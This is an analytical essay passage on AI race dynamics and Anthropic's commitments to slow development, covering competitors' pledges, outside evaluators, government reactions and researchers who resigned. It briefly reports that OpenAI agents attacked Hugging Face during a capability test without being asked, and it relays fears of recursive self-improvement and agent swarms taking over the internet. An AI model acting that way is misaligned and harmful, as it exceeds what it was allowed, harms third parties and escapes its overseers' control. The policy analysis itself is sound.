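| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

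These conditional commitments don't cover the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic has several careful competitors and a careless one close behind. Even if each competitor is likely to be careful enough, it may be unlikely that all of them are, as with the neighbours at the lake. One careless company releases Anthropic from its promise to the careful ones. Regan would have the willing companies look for the best plan they could carry out together despite the careless one, but Anthropic has not promised to delay with only some of its competitors.

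The promise to delay while ahead also has a built-in limit. If Anthropic leads by three months and its rivals don't slow down, a three-month delay will use up the lead, and the promise will lapse whether or not the model is safe.

Anthropic can do more than it has promised. When it released version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in version 3.4 it says it would strongly consider pausing even outside these three situations. Conscientious managers could use that freedom well, but rivals cannot rely on them to do so. Rivals would also have to trust Anthropic's judgement about whether the conditions hold, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

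### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defends the new approach in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues against commitments that would require Anthropic to pause alone. He thinks a public commitment works well when it sets a demanding target that staff can reach, as the earlier policy did for protections against people who trick Claude into helping with weapons. If nobody knows how to reach the target in time, staff have an incentive to reinterpret it. He also doubts that a pause by one company would get the others to stop.

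Karnofsky denies that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks many of Anthropic's rivals are less worried about the risks than he is and would want to go fast even if everyone could agree to slow down. This is his answer to the worry that Anthropic, by giving up its earlier commitment, has announced that it will be the first to defect.

What a rival wants makes a difference to what could change its behaviour:

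| What the rival wants | If Anthropic alone pauses | If everyone could sign an enforceable pause |
|---|---|---|
| To race, but it prefers a general pause to a general race | Races | Signs |
| To pause, if it can be sure that others will | May pause | Signs |
| To race even if everyone else would pause | Races | Refuses |

If the rivals are all of the last kind, there was no chance of cooperation for Anthropic to destroy by withdrawing its pledge. That helps Karnofsky's case, but it also makes voluntary coordination look hopeless. Somebody would have to persuade the rivals that the danger is real, or force them to slow down. Anthropic can still call this a collective action problem, in the loose sense that no company can control the total risk alone. But people who hear the phrase usually assume that the companies all want the same thing and merely can't trust each other, which Karnofsky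 denies.

What companies want can change too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, both players may pause, both may race, each may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the prize is. The last situation ends when the player behind comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought. If the model is right, a frightening incident could lead a rival that wanted to race to seek an agreement instead.

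Such an incident happened in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities. Nobody had asked them to. By September the heads of several rival companies were saying that AI development should slow down, so a judgement made in February about what they want may already be out of date.

### What Anthropic does alone

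In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

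He proposes three steps, which differ in whose help they need. Anthropic has committed on its own to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would require other companies in democratic countries to join in, and some of this could break competition law without government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian states, which, according to The New Indian Express, has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

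It makes sense to begin with the evaluators because they can be useful at Anthropic even if no other company admits them. Unlike in the lake example, this step doesn't need a minimum number of participants to work. It also makes later agreement easier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should work out standards together while they wait for laws, and that this will go better if permanent evaluators check what each company does.

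By November, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Amodei (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. No particular incident had prompted it. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

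Amodei wants stricter legal requirements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days and giving the government power to block unsafe models.

| | What Anthropic says it does alone | What Amodei proposes for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access, required by law |
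| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 14 days | Possibly 60 to 90 days |
| Slowing down | At least six weeks' delay to one training run | No training or deployment beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety |

The legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long as the six weeks Anthropic has adopted. One would expect this from a company that thinks restraint does more good, and sets it back less, when its rivals are restrained too. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it could lose nearly half its lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks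 about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

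Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, points out that only the fear of authoritarian states depends on who else would pause. He would like Amodei to answer a question from another blogger, Scott Alexander, about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. This is a good question for anyone who says that rivals leave them no choice. If Amodei would welcome a universal pause, then Anthropic is doing the best it can given that others refuse to pause. If he wouldn't, then Anthropic would go on building AI even if everyone else were willing to stop, and its rivals' conduct only partly explains what it does.

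### Evidence for a race to the top

Amodei hopes Anthropic can start what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to use the market to get other companies to adopt them. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence in the November essay comes from recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

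This story is plausible because good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But it comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports, and he gives no figures. A company that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it, or may adopt it only on paper. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, so other companies may get a false impression of what attracts people.

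OpenAI provided better evidence when it publicly matched a rival's specific commitment within hours. On the day of Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators "a great idea" and promised that his company would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). It is less clear how well the companies have kept their word. Mowshowitz welcomes the fact that they are letting evaluators in, but writes that they are not giving the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. In laboratory experiments, too, followers usually contribute less than the person who goes first.

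Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't leading can still set an example, though with less force. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason to doubt the strategy, because if Anthropic could pull others towards safety from second place, it has less excuse for racing them to be first. He also thinks the "top" it is pulling them towards is still woefully inadequate. To settle this, we would need to know how much an extra month of lead improves safety and how much it speeds up rivals, and Amodei has not estimated either.

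### What rivals and governments did

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied "Dario is right" to the September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. If these men meant what they said, some of Anthropic's rivals would accept a general slowdown, and Karnofsky's description no longer fits them. But supporting a slowdown commits them to little while nobody can enforce one.

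OpenAI also held back some work, although it probably wasn't following Anthropic. Axios reported in August, before Amodei's essay, that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in late September, after more trouble with the company's agents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. A company that stops after its own agents misbehave may just be repairing a product, but these pauses still count against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible.

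Employees went further than their employers. More than 1,300 of them, from every US frontier AI company, signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. A letter like this helps people find out who is willing, since those at each company can now see how many others share their worry.

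Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Governments did make some smaller moves towards cooperation. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

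A real limit on the pace of AI would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express compares it with the test ban treaty of 1963, which covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre that is training a better AI looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies might solve this problem for Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can't reassure the United States and a rival country about each other unless both countries let them in.

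### Who checks, and who decides

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he gives the example of Anthropic's stock market listing, which Amodei did not delay despite his worries.

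The listing makes Amodei's promise to stop harder to believe. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November from investors, many of whom presumably expect it to grow, and its future managers will have to answer to them. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since on his theory Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have much influence, and that takes a great deal of money. Mowshowitz doubts the promise because he sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that AI couldn't be built safely, or why he would then stop.

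Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it. An evaluator invited by the company has no such power. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this, since he now wants the law to require evaluators and the government to be able to block models. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Karpf could reply that until such a law exists, the company still decides what to do with its evaluators' findings.

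The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin. It also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, while Amodei later presented it to the public as leadership.

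Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors don't regard the delay as a sacrifice, rivals have less reason to see it as proof that Anthropic means what it says. Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June, is a stronger example. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding it back.

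The writer is more critical of promises that depend on everyone else. In June he said that Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did "never has to be kept", since some rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair, because a single refusal would release Anthropic from the pledge. Amodei's later steps don't depend on every rival doing the same, and a critic who wants companies to act without waiting for their rivals should give him some credit for that.

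### Those who would not build it

Some of Anthropic's critics think it is a mistake even to ask how fast to develop AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposals would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances.

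Mowshowitz comes close to this view in *Being Against Handoverism*. He thinks most developers privately expect to end up handing control to their AI systems, know that the public doesn't want this, and have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

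A legal ban would address that feeling because it would bind all American developers at once, so none would have to give up its place to a domestic rival. It would not bind developers in other countries. That is Amodei's first reason for not pausing, but Mowshowitz thinks America's lead makes it less of an obstacle than Amodei supposes. Someone can therefore support a ban without believing that one company would do any good by closing down on its own. To justify closing down, they would also need to argue either that the company's departure would slow the others, or that taking part in such a project is wrong even when leaving changes nothing, as people who worry about complicity might say.

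Several researchers have left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to let their values govern their actions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone.

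The companies can usually replace a researcher who resigns, so the lost work may not matter much. The resignation may matter more as a signal to other people. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes his warning easier to believe. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation helped bring safety worries into the mainstream just before Amodei's first essay. If so, Coxon may have influenced the industry more by leaving than he could have by staying, though that would be less true of the tenth person to resign than of the first.

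Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, shares much of the critics' worry and went to work at Anthropic anyway. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk on everyone, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He makes no exception for Anthropic, which he thinks is also exposed to the pressures of the race. He joined to help shape Claude's character.

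Carlsmith could do good by working at Anthropic even if Anthropic should not exist. In the example of the four developers, the careful one raised the total risk from 27.1% to 28.6% by joining. An employee who reduced that developer's own risk from 2% to 1.5% would lower the total to 28.2%, which is still higher than if the developer had never joined.

He would also have to count his other effects. A respected critic who takes a job at Anthropic may reassure recruits and customers, which would help it grow and put more pressure on its rivals. In the same example, the benefit of his work would disappear if that pressure raised each rival's risk from 10% to about 10.15%, a change far too small for anyone to measure.
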